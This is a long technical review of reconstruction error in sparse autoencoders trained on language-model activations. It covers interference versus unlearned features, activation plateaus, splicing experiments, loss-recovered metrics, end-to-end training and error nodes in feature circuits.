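They compared the latents of the two new SAEs using automated interpretability. They gave Llama 3.1 70B examples of text that activated a latent and had it write an explanation, then predict from that explanation alone whether the latent would fire on other text. Averaged over 1,000 random latents from each SAE, the scores were about five percentage points higher for the linear error.

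These differences point in the expected direction, but they are small, and the tests favour the linear error by construction. If the activation is Σ fᵢwᵢ, the linear error is

Bx = Σ fᵢ(Bwᵢ)

The linear error is a sum of the same features as the activation, with the same strengths but in new directions, so it is as sparse as the activation for any linear map B. An SAE could therefore find interpretable latents in the linear error even if none of that error came from unlearned features.

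The new SAE also explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error. This figure is hard to interpret without a control, such as the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues used. Even pure interference error would contain structure that an SAE could learn, because it lies along directions in the original dictionary.

Engels and colleagues also used their second-pass method, with SAE reconstructions standing in for activations, to control each source of error. Removing latents from the dictionary imitated unlearned features. Gaussian noise added to the input imitated the dense component, and Gaussian noise added to the output imitated introduced error. They then estimated the size of the last two sources from the regressions, without using the true amounts. The correlations between the noise they added and the amounts they estimated were:

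| Where they added the noise | Estimated dense component | Estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the SAE | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Output of the SAE | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method can therefore distinguish the two kinds of noise, at least in this setting. The 0.14 suggests that a little of the dense component may leak into the estimate of introduced error, as Engels and colleagues note. High correlations also don't guarantee that the estimates are the right size, since estimates that were always double the true value would still have a correlation of 1.

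This is also an easier problem than finding interference. The noise on the output was independent of the activation, so no linear map could have predicted it. Real interference depends on which features are active and how strongly.

### Where interference would fall

A linearly predictable error doesn't require superposition. Principal component analysis is a standard method that keeps the k directions with the most variance and discards the rest. If P is the projection onto the directions it keeps, then for activations with a mean of zero

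x̂ = Px

x − x̂ = (I − P)x

A linear autoencoder's error is an exact linear function of its input x, so a linear map predicts it with an R² of 1 and there is no nonlinear error. This holds for any data, including Gaussian noise that contains no features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses a linear autoencoder as a simplified model of an SAE. SAEs may behave partly like this, because training on squared error favors reconstructing high-variance directions over the others.

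The size regression is harder to pass in this way. For Gaussian data centred on zero, x and −x are equally likely and give errors of the same size, so the best linear prediction is the average size, and R² is 0. The high scores that Engels and colleagues measured therefore rule out an error made only of symmetric noise. They don't show that the error comes from overlapping features, since perpendicular features that the SAE hasn't learned would pass even more easily.

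In the random-direction model, an encoder that picks the right latents but gets their strengths wrong because of interference has a relative squared error of s/d + (s/d)². Its reconstruction is, on average, (1 + s/d) times the activation, plus a remainder that depends on which features are active together. A linear map can predict the overshoot, which accounts for the (s/d)² term, but almost none of the remainder, which accounts for the s/d term.

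In Gemma 2 2B, a linear map could therefore predict about 2.5% of this interference error with 60 active features and about 15% with 400. Errors from false latents should also be mostly nonlinear, because they depend on which readings pass a threshold. But a linear map may recover some of a missed feature if it is so weak that the encoder always misses it, because the SAE has in effect not learned it.

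So interference of this kind can't explain most of the linear error. Unlearned features are the obvious alternative explanation, because the linear error shrinks as the dictionary grows.

Interference could account for more of the nonlinear error, but misjudged strengths alone don't seem to produce that much. For s/d to reach 16% in Gemma 2 9B, about 570 equally strong features would have to be active. The formula assumes that the SAE picks the right latents, which an SAE with an L0 of 60 can't do for 570 features. A large interference error would therefore have to come mainly from wrong choices of latents. Gradient pursuit should have corrected some of those choices, but it barely changed the nonlinear error. Possible explanations include gradient pursuit also choosing the wrong latents, the limit on active latents, and parts of the activation that the dictionary can't represent.

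### Why the method fails on random directions

In one of their controls, Engels and colleagues first made no assumptions about how real features are arranged. They generated activations by summing random directions, drawn from a set of 100,000 in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time and frequencies that followed a power law. To simulate an SAE, they kept some of the features in each sum and left out the rest. They added no noise or encoder mistakes, so the nonlinear error should have been zero however many features they left out. Instead, as that number changed, the variance explained by the simulated reconstruction plus the linear prediction of its error traced a parabola, with its lowest point in the middle.

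A short calculation suggests why. Say the features that the simulated SAE keeps account for a share q of the variance. With so many random directions, both the kept and the missing features are spread almost evenly over all 4,000 dimensions. No direction contains mainly missing features, and the best linear prediction of the missing part is simply (1 − q)x. This leaves

nonlinear FVU = q(1 − q)

which is zero when the SAE keeps all the features or none of them, and 25% when it keeps half of the variance. The power-law frequencies make this only an approximation to the actual experiment, but it gives the right shape.

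The simulated SAE perfectly reads every feature it keeps, so its encoder introduces none of this error. The cross-talk occurs in the regression, where the linear map that reads the missing features also picks up the kept ones. Superposition can therefore create nonlinear error without causing any encoder mistakes.

We can compare this calculation with Gemma 2 9B by using the fitted curve for the total error:

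| Latents | Total FVU | Nonlinear FVU with random directions | Nonlinear FVU from the measured trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% | 21% | about 16% |
| About 1 million | 22% | 17% | about 16% |

For the smaller dictionary, the measured nonlinear error is lower than random directions would produce even with a perfect encoder, and encoder mistakes should widen the gap. The unlearned features in this layer therefore seem to share fewer directions with the learned ones than random features would. This agrees with Engels and colleagues' suggestion that unlearned features lie largely in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the learned ones. With a million latents, the measured error and the error expected from random directions are too close to distinguish.

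The estimates of cross-talk from random directions may therefore be too high, at least for overlaps between common and rare features. Engels and colleagues weren't surprised that random vectors made a poor test, and cite work by Giglemiani and co-workers, who found that synthetic activations respond to perturbations the way sums of real SAE latents do only if they match the sparsity and cosine similarities of those latents.

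The successful control also has a weakness, because its features were SAE latents. The model's true features may overlap more than the latents do, as Costa and colleagues' argument about one-pass encoders would suggest. If so, the method could work on reconstructions and still fail on real activations. Nobody can check which control is closer to a language model without knowing the true features.

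### Replications and criticism

The closest thing to a replication supports the pattern but not necessarily the explanation. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models, using only medical text (about 50 million tokens). These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. On Gemma 2 9B, a linear map also predicted both the size and the direction of the medical SAEs' error less well. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a specialised dictionary learns most of the linear features in its domain and leaves a smaller, mostly nonlinear error.

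A drop in R² fits the model of unlearned features but is weak evidence for it. With random directions, the R² for the error vector is 1 − q, which equals the total FVU. Any SAE with a smaller error would therefore also have a less predictable error.

O'Neill and colleagues also report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs. They define nonlinear FVU as a share of the activation's variance, so the amount of nonlinear error increased, although they describe the result as a larger nonlinear share of a smaller error. The medical SAEs may have learned many missing features while making more mistakes with the features they had. Cross-talk in the regression could also produce a larger nonlinear error, so this result doesn't establish the cause.

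Shi and colleagues accept the measurements but caution that the predictable structure in the linear error need not be a set of interpretable features, and that the remainder need not consist of nonlinear features. They also warn against linking the error that remains in very large SAEs to the minimum cross-talk that superposition forces on linear readouts. That minimum applies to a linear estimate of every feature's strength, whereas an SAE is nonlinear and its reconstruction error is in activation space. The minimum also depends on n and d, and adding latents changes neither. A nonlinear error that stays constant as the dictionary grows is therefore not a measurement of that minimum.

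Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked for the dense component in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* by studying latents that fire on a large share of tokens. These latents tend to form pairs that point in opposite directions. When the researchers removed the subspace these latents span and retrained the SAEs, fewer new dense latents appeared, which suggests that the density comes from the activations rather than from SAE training.

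In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues added a 24-dimensional linear channel alongside SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The number of dense latents fell by up to 84%, and the channel mostly captured the top principal components and a few outlier dimensions. Engels and colleagues proposed a similar approach, adding dense side channels for the subspaces that SAEs fail to learn.

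Both results are evidence that activations contain dense structure, but the error probably doesn't consist of that structure. Ordinary SAEs already reconstruct much of the dense structure with their dense latents. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, error along the first principal component made up less than 0.3% of the total reconstruction error. By assumption, Dense(x) also doesn't fit in a low-dimensional subspace, so a component that fits in 24 dimensions is not Dense(x).

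A dominant component that the SAE reconstructs well makes the reported FVU lower than the FVU for the rest of the activation. If the component holds a share v of the variance and contributes almost no error, the FVU for the rest is 1/(1 − v) times the reported figure. Delisle and Tan measured a share of 70% in Gemma 2 9B, which gives a factor of 3.3 and would raise a nonlinear FVU of 16% to about 53%. The correction would be much smaller if the component's dominance comes mainly from the early tokens that Engels and colleagues left out.

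## What happens when the reconstruction replaces the activation

Two errors of the same length can damage a language model's predictions by very different amounts, depending on their direction. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether the direction of SAE errors matters, using GPT-2 small (an OpenAI model from 2019 with d = 768) and public SAEs with about 25,000 latents.

For each activation, Gurnee measured the distance to its reconstruction and drew a random vector at the same distance. Each replacement was spliced into the model in turn. Gurnee then compared the new next-token predictions with the original ones using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

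KL = Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over every possible next token t

P is the model's normal prediction and Q is its prediction after the replacement. The KL divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as they become more different.

Over 2 million tokens of text, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, depending on the layer. When Gurnee repeated the test on the outputs of attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. A smaller effect is unsurprising, because one attention output is only a small part of the residual stream.

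An SAE may make similar errors throughout a passage, and these could have added up when attention combined them, whereas independent random errors tend to cancel. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token, the 32nd in each passage. All the effects were smaller, but the reconstruction still changed the prediction at that token more than twice as much as a random vector did. The reconstructions' reduced length didn't explain the residual-stream gap either, although changes in length accounted for more of the gap in attention outputs, which was smaller.

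The gap varied a lot between tokens. Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random vectors each. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and many did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers, but they had nothing obvious in common.

### Why errors along features might do more damage

A model that computes with overlapping features has to keep interference from building up across layers. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, suggest that the model might suppress feature readings below some threshold. Small random errors would then do little harm, because they change every reading only slightly. An error of the same length that lies along a few features changes those features' readings much more.

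In the earlier example from Gemma 2 2B, 60 features are active, each with strength 1. If the encoder picks the right latents and only misjudges their strengths, the error has a length of about 1.3. A random error of that length would change a typical reading by 0.03. An error spread over the 60 active features changes each one by 0.16. An error along a single inactive feature would raise that feature's reading from 0 to 1.3, which is above any plausible threshold.

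Heimersheim and Mendel looked for this tolerance in GPT-2 small. They rotated early-layer activations in random directions and measured the change in the model's predictions. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, a flat region they call an activation plateau. Artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, had no such plateau. Moving a real activation towards another real activation also ended the plateau sooner than moving it towards an artificial one. Error correction would predict this if the difference between two real activations is a sum of a few hundred features.

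One commenter on Gurnee's results used the same idea to defend SAEs. If an SAE has the right directions but slightly wrong strengths, all of its error lies along directions that later layers read. The unusual damage would then be a sign that the SAE had found the right features. The commenter was less sure what to expect if the directions were wrong as well.

This argument works better for some interference errors than for others. If "French" reads 1.16 instead of 1, it is above the threshold either way, but a false "legal document" latent with a strength of 0.54 could switch on a computation that should have stayed off. So we might expect most of the damage to come from choosing the wrong latents. The argument also implies that nearly every reconstruction does more damage than a random vector, but Gurnee found many that didn't.

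Unlearned features could produce the same result. If the dictionary has no latent for "sarcasm", later layers lose a feature they use, although no interference has occurred. So even if we showed conclusively that SAE errors lie along sensitive feature directions, we wouldn't know whether interference or unlearned features caused them.

Plateaus don't require superposition either. A model that gives correct answers on many slightly different inputs has to be insensitive to most small differences between them. If it also reads information along particular directions, it will be more sensitive to changes in those directions than to random ones. This would be true even if all its features were perpendicular.

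### A fairer random baseline

Gurnee's random vectors were isotropic, meaning that every direction was equally likely. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and later layers have presumably learned to use the high-variance directions. SAE errors probably lie mostly in those directions too.

An error concentrated in the dimensions that affect the model's predictions could easily create a gap as large as Gurnee's. Suppose that only 100 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions affect its predictions, and that damage grows with the square of the error's length. An isotropic error has about 13% of its squared length in those 100 dimensions. An error of the same length that lies entirely within them would do nearly eight times the damage, whether or not it lined up with any feature.

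Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared five kinds of random direction:

| Baseline | Direction of the change | Subtracts the original activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Any direction, all equally likely | No |
| Cov-random difference | From the original activation towards an artificial one with realistic mean and covariance | Yes |
| Cov-random mixture | The difference between two such artificial activations | No |
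| Real difference | From the original activation towards a real one from other text | Yes |
| Real mixture | The difference between two real activations from other text | No |

The last column matters because moving a fraction α of the way from x to another activation x′ gives

(1 − α)x + αx′

A move of 30% therefore weakens every feature in the original activation by 30% and adds something new. A mixture leaves the original features unchanged, apart from chance overlaps. Lee and Heimersheim found that differences changed the predictions more than mixtures did. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic had earlier found that removing an active latent does much more harm than doubling its strength, although both changes have the same length. If that holds generally, a latent that the encoder misses should do more harm than an equally large overestimate.

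Real directions lost most of their sensitivity advantage over artificial ones when mixtures were used instead of differences. Heimersheim and Mendel had used differences, and an edit to their post says this may largely explain why real directions seemed more sensitive. The edit doesn't change their separate finding that real activations have plateaus and artificial ones don't.

Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment. Reconstructions still did far more damage than isotropic vectors, but the two mixture baselines came much closer to matching the reconstructions. At layer 6, cov-random mixtures did nearly as much damage as reconstructions from SAEs with a range of L0 values. Results at other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why.

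Even the mixtures may be slightly too gentle a comparison, because replacing the activation with its reconstruction subtracts some of the original, which a mixture doesn't do. The best reconstruction from a given set of latents is perpendicular to its error, so the error includes part of the original activation. If the error's squared length is 20% of the activation's, its cosine similarity with the activation is √0.2, or about 0.45.

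The correction refutes the claim that SAE errors are strangely harmful for their size, at least in most layers of GPT-2 small. It doesn't show that they avoid feature directions. If activations are sums of features, a real mixture is also a sum of features:

x₁ − x₂ = Σ (fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂))wᵢ

An error made of features, whether from interference or omission, might therefore do about as much damage as a real mixture, which is roughly what Lee and Heimersheim found.

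The cov-random mixture is harder for the error-correction account to explain. It has realistic covariance but no tendency to concentrate on a few features, and it did almost as much damage as the real mixture. So the covariance of the activations seems to explain most of the damage in GPT-2 small, without the model being especially sensitive to features. Gurnee's ratio is therefore little evidence for interference and no evidence against it.

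### Building activations out of latents

If a model computes with SAE latents, it should treat an artificial activation made of them like a real one. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues tested this at an early layer of GPT-2 small in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024). They moved real activations towards several kinds of target and recorded how far each one had moved when the final layer's activation changed most sharply.

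The average distance was 20.6 for real targets and 26.2 for random targets with realistic covariance. Replacing each active latent of a real activation with another that fires about as often raised the average to 24.8. When Giglemiani and colleagues also matched how much each latent overlapped with the strongest one, the average fell to 21.7, close to the real value. The latents in an activation are therefore related, and their arrangement matters. Part of this result came from the synthetic targets lying at different distances. The two kinds became more alike when the researchers measured each move as a fraction of the distance to its target.

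These targets used the difference directions that Lee and Heimersheim criticise, so the comparison with random targets is less informative than it looks. A second test avoids that problem by moving the synthetic activations in random directions. Neither kind of synthetic activation had a plateau as flat as those around real activations.

SAE reconstructions did much better. Moving towards the reconstruction of a real activation gave an average of 20.7, compared with 20.6 for moving towards the activation itself, and reconstructions had plateaus too. So the reconstruction error doesn't seem to push activations out of the region where the model behaves normally. The damage more likely comes from lost or altered information than from the model receiving an input it can't process.

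Giglemiani and colleagues also found that latents that fired together overlapped by 0.29 on average, whereas two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by 0.04. About 21 latents fired on a typical well-reconstructed activation. The strongest accounted for about half of the total strength, and the next for about a tenth.

The strongest latent overlapped with the others by 0.18 on average, so it would add about 18% of its own strength to a typical latent's reading if the encoder used the decoder directions. The second-strongest latent is only about 20% as strong as the strongest, so this cross-talk would be nearly as large as its signal. An encoder can learn separate directions and offsets to cancel much of the cross-talk, because it is systematic. The measurement comes from one early layer and 10-token inputs, and it concerns latents rather than true features, but it suggests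 that assuming random directions can badly underestimate interference between latents that fire together.

### Sensitivity to features in newer models

Gurnee's experiment, the corrected baselines and the synthetic activations all date from 2024 and use GPT-2 small, a poor guide to later models. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues found in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) that the regions where small changes to activations barely affect a model's output become more sharply defined with more training and in larger models.

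In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced how plateaus form in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter with each additional layer between the changed activation and the measurement. Freezing the outputs of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, removed the plateaus, while freezing attention had little effect. An error that enters early passes through more MLPs than one that enters late, which may be one reason why the damage from splicing in a reconstruction varies between layers.

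The best test of feature-specific sensitivity so far is by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction and recorded how far it had to go before the activation near the end of the model changed by a set amount. They then repeated this for mixtures of two directions and fitted the curve

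(a/a₁)^p + (b/a₂)^p = 1

Here a and b are the components of the change along the two directions where the plateau ends, and a₁ and a₂ are the sizes needed to end the plateau along each direction alone. If p = 2, a mixture is as effective as a pure direction after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each. If p is above 2, the model responds less to the mixture, so the pure directions have some special status.

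A value of p above 2 matters for superposition because it lets the response single out more than d directions. With p = 2, a single d × d matrix describes the response, and such a matrix can't single out more than d.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found these average values in Gemma 2 9B:

| Directions | p |
|---|---|
| Isotropic random | 2.03 |
| Principal components | 2.03 |
| Averaged differences between random pairs of real activations | 2.05 |
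| Frequently active SAE latents | 2.28 |
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 |

The directions in the random-pair control have the covariance of real activations but still give a value close to 2, so covariance alone can't explain the result for latents. The matched-prompt result replicated in five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-1.7B, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested SAE latents only in Gemma.

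The effect is real but fairly small. With p = 2.28, an even mixture of two equally sensitive latents has to be only 4% longer than a single latent to end the plateau. The experiments tested pairs, so applying the same formula to many perpendicular features is a big extrapolation. If it held, an error spread over all 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B would have to be about 1.3 times as long as one spread over 60 features to end the plateau.

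The true effect may be larger, because these directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. A p of 3 to 3.4 would raise the factor of 1.3 to between 2.0 and 2.3, so interference errors could do considerably more damage than random errors of the same size.

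Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that this result may have another explanation. Activations may lie on a lower-dimensional curved surface, and the model may push stray activations back onto it, which could also make the model more sensitive to some directions. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with a high p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. A high p therefore seems to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

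Results in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) suggest that artificial activations can be a misleading baseline, even when they have the same mean and covariance as real ones. In Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models, two real activations usually lie in separate regions, with a boundary between them where small movements have large effects. Pairs of these artificial activations usually lack this boundary. Artificial activations also tend to shrink as they pass through the next layers, while real ones grow.

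This shows that newer models respond to structure that covariance doesn't capture. It doesn't overturn Lee and Heimersheim's result, because they used artificial activations only to choose directions and always started from a real activation. But the agreement between real and artificial mixtures in GPT-2 small may not hold in newer models, so real mixtures are the safer baseline for repeating Gurnee's experiment on them.

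### The damage from each part of the error

Engels and colleagues split the SAE error into a linear part, which a linear map of the activation predicts, and a nonlinear remainder. To measure the damage from each, they replaced the activation with the reconstruction plus one part, leaving out only the other, and checked how much of the lost performance came back. They used SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

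Engels and colleagues compared the results with two simple predictions, one based on the length of each part and one on the share of variance it restored. Both were reasonably accurate. The linear and nonlinear errors each raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size, though the linear error may have raised it slightly more than its size would predict.

The nonlinear error therefore hurts the model's performance. If it were isotropic noise and Gemma responded to such noise as GPT-2 small does, restoring the nonlinear part should have helped much less than restoring an equally large linear part. The result is consistent with an error in directions the model uses, which is where interference errors would lie.

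This result gives no sign that interference errors are especially damaging, though. Equal damage is consistent with two different explanations. If the nonlinear error were mostly interference and the linear error mostly unlearned features, both would lie along feature directions, so we would expect them to do similar damage for their size. We would expect the same if neither error had anything to do with features but both had the covariance of real activations.

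### Why "loss recovered" flatters SAEs

Researchers often report the damage from splicing as a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (spliced loss − normal loss) ÷ (ablated loss − normal loss)

The ablated loss is the model's loss after the researcher deletes the activation, usually by setting it to zero. Loss recovered is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for one that does as badly as deletion.

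The denominator of loss recovered is very large for the residual stream, because deleting the stream is so destructive. Suppose a model has a normal loss of 2.0 nats per token (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), a spliced loss of 2.2 and an ablated loss of 13. Its loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/11, or 98.2%, which sounds nearly perfect, but the rise of 0.2 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about 18% on average.

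A compute-equivalent measure gives the amount of training compute that would produce the spliced loss. Calculating it requires a scaling curve, which shows how the loss of similar models falls with training compute. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute also has a loss of 2.2, splicing in the SAE raises the loss as much as cutting training compute by 90%. The losses in this example are invented, but they give the same two scores as Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 SAE.

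The two measures differ so much because reducing loss takes far more compute as models get better. Going from a loss of 13 to 3 takes little training, while going from 2.2 to 2.0 can take most of the training compute. A compute-equivalent score reflects this, but it requires a series of comparable models, which researchers often don't have. It also measures only the total damage, not which features are missing or what caused the error.

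Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead of zero. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that this is a stricter test, because the average already contains much of what all tokens share. If the ablated loss in the example fell from 13 to 7, the loss recovered would fall from 98.2% to 96%. The stricter test is an improvement, but a score of 96% still makes a tenfold reduction in compute look minor.

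Loss can also miss changes that KL divergence detects. If the original and spliced models assign the same probability to the correct token but different probabilities to the other tokens, the loss doesn't change. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) goes further and argues that the field needs measures of how reconstructions affect the text a model generates.

### Splicing in newer models

Replacing a model's activations with reconstructions from recent SAEs still changes its predictions noticeably. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained an ordinary TopK SAE on layer 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With 64 active latents, this replacement raised the loss by 0.10 nats.

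*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports results for a shared sparse code with a separate decoder for each model. On models used to build the code, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, the reconstructions left 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained. Replacing the activations with these reconstructions raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.15 nats and gave a KL divergence of 0.17 to 0.44 nats.

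If text followed the original model's predictions exactly, the average rise in loss would equal the KL divergence. On real text, the KL divergence was considerably larger than the rise in loss, so some of the changes in prediction must have made the correct token more likely and partly offset the harm. A small rise in loss therefore doesn't mean that the spliced model makes the same predictions as the original.

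The size of the error was also a poor predictor of the increase in loss across models. In one version of the code, Qwen's reconstruction left 53% of the variance unexplained and raised the loss by 0.05 nats, while Llama's left 32% unexplained and raised it by 0.15 nats. Qwen's massive activations were especially hard to reconstruct, so much of its error may lie where precision has little effect on the loss. These figures include no comparison with random errors of the same length, so they can't be used to determine whether Gurnee's gap exists in these models.

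Zeng and colleagues also report a case where splicing in the reconstruction improved the predictions. For each token, their ScopeSAE uses the layer whose activation contributes most to predicting the next token. With 64 active latents, its reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.20 nats. They attribute this to the SAE removing parts of the activation perpendicular to the direction that improves the prediction.

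That would be a striking example of harmless or even harmful material in the error, but the method uses the correct next token to choose the layer. This gives the procedure information about the answer that the model doesn't have, which may explain some of the improvement. A fairer test would choose the layer without knowing the correct token, so the current result isn't good evidence that ordinary SAEs leave out noise.

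### Training on the model's predictions

If some errors are much more damaging than others of the same size, an SAE should be able to reduce the damaging ones by accepting more of the others. End-to-end training is meant to do this by minimising the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with the reconstruction spliced in, rather than by reconstructing the activation as closely as possible. Dan Braun and co-workers introduced the method in 2024, along with a variant that is also trained to match the activations in later layers.

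Lee and Heimersheim note that end-to-end SAEs generally have large reconstruction errors but change the model's predictions little. When they lengthened these errors at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the predictions stayed nearly the same up to a length of about 50 and then changed rapidly. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. The errors of ordinary SAEs behaved much more like cov-random mixtures.

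Lee and Heimersheim were surprised to find that the end-to-end latents were no more influential than ordinary ones. If end-to-end training worked by finding the features the model uses, we would expect its latents to have stronger effects. The researchers suggest that the latents may instead be spread more evenly over all directions, including ones that matter little.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) showed that a short final phase of end-to-end training gives most of the benefit. Karvonen trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M in the usual way, then switched to a combination of KL divergence and squared error for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the rise in loss from splicing in the reconstruction by 20–50%. The method matched or beat full end-to-end training in most comparisons, although it did worse on Gemma with only 20 active latents.

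Other methods removed much of the same damage. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the SAE fixed and trains small corrections to the language model's weights around it. Karvonen tested this method and a simple linear correction added after the SAE. Combining the methods helped little more than fine-tuning alone, which suggests that they all fix the same easily corrected error.

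That error seems quite simple. A correction of rank 2, which can respond to only two combinations of its inputs, gave more than half of the benefit of full fine-tuning. Such a correction could fix a bias that affects many latents in the same way, such as a few important directions that the SAE consistently underestimates, but it couldn't fix thousands of independent patterns of cross-talk, one for each latent. Some interference might be systematic enough to fix this way, but random interference would not be.

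Less damage also doesn't prove that the SAE's reconstructions are more accurate, because training on the output can reward errors that cancel each other. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) shows this with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. Splicing in transcoders at many layers raised the loss by as little as 0.18 nats when each one received the original model's activations, as it had in training. When they received activations altered by the transcoders before them, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5 nats. Transcoders trained on altered activations did badly when given the original model's activations, because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate their own MLPs.

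A single SAE has fewer opportunities to do this, but Karvonen notes that different activations can lead to the same prediction, and that training on KL divergence alone usually makes the reconstruction worse. *ReSAE* (2026) shows that a larger reconstruction error can do less damage. An SAE variant that replaced four layers of Pythia-1.4B explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs at every level of sparsity, but did less damage when each layer's reconstruction started from the original activation. With 320 active latents, the loss with the variant in place was 2.40 nats, against 2.26 for the unmodified model.

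After Karvonen's fine-tuning, 50–80% of the damage from using the reconstruction remained. Full end-to-end training generally did no better for the same amount of data, so training on squared error doesn't fully explain the remaining damage. It could also come from features the dictionary lacks, interference that a one-pass encoder can't correct, or the limit on active latents.

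## Whether the error carries information the model uses

If the reconstruction error were pure interference, it would give later layers no information about the prompt beyond what the active features already provide. Researchers have tested this by treating the error as a separate part of the computation and changing it while leaving the reconstruction alone. Replacing the activations with their reconstruction can't settle the question, because it shows only how much worse the model predicts without the error.

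Suppose the feature "plural subject" has strength 1 after "The teachers" and 0 after "The teacher". A researcher runs the model on "The teacher" but, at one layer, uses the error from "The teachers". The effect on the choice between "is" and "are" depends on what the encoder did with the feature in the plural prompt:

| Encoder's treatment of "plural subject" | Error along that feature | Expected effect of the swap |
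|---|---|---|
| Overestimates it at 1.16 because of cross-talk | −0.16 | Slightly favours "is" |
| Underestimates it at 0.9 | 0.1 | Slightly favours "are" |
| Misses it because of cross-talk | 1 | Strongly favours "are" |
| Has no latent for it | 1 | Strongly favours "are" |

An error unrelated to the prompt would favour "are" about as often as "is", so its effect would average out over many pairs of prompts. A consistent effect therefore rules out that kind of noise, but not interference, because a feature that the encoder misses because of cross-talk leaves the same error as a feature with no latent.

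### Error nodes in feature circuits

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that accounts for some behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE latents in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They wrote each activation as its reconstruction plus its error, and included the error in the circuit as a unit called an error node. This sum is exact, so the rewritten model gives the same outputs as the original. Unlike a latent, which is one number that people can often describe, an error node is a whole vector with no description.

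To measure a node's importance by patching, they give it the value it has on another prompt and record the change in a score m, such as log P("are") − log P("is"):

indirect effect = m(with the patched node) − m(original run)

Doing this separately for every node is slow, so they estimate the effect by multiplying the change in the node's value by the gradient of m. A more accurate version averages the gradient over ten points between the two values.

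Ablation measures what the model can do without a node. Marks and colleagues replace the value of every node outside the circuit with its average over the dataset, then calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model, C is the circuit alone and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. A circuit that performs as well as the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0.

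In Marks and colleagues' experiments on subject-verb agreement, circuits of fewer than 100 nodes retained most of the model's performance. The SAE errors accounted for only 1–15% of the variance, but removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm. The errors alone weren't enough to sustain performance, since ablating a few important nodes destroyed it even when every error was left in place.

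Error nodes can be much larger than this. The SAEs in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), with an L0 of about 100, left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22 on the task prompts. The researchers computed each error on the original prompt and then held it fixed. The error nodes therefore keep whatever they contained on that prompt, which can improve a circuit's score.

### The agreement circuit in Gemma 2 2B

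In 2025, a team at AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, studied what such error nodes do. They used Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model. In their task, a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, so after "The girls that the assistants hate" the model has to choose a verb that agrees with "girls".

The team found that average faithfulness could be misleading. When the model barely prefers the right verb, the score's denominator is close to zero and the score can fall far outside 0 to 1. They therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 examples on which the model was confident. This lowered the average for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining examples and failed almost completely on the others.

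They then ablated the residual-stream errors at the last token before the verb in every layer except the final two, which reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Next, they kept the errors ablated but restored some latents to their values from the undisturbed run. Restoring about 25 latents at layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to roughly 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the version of the experiment. Restoring latents at layers 16 and 17 alone had little effect.

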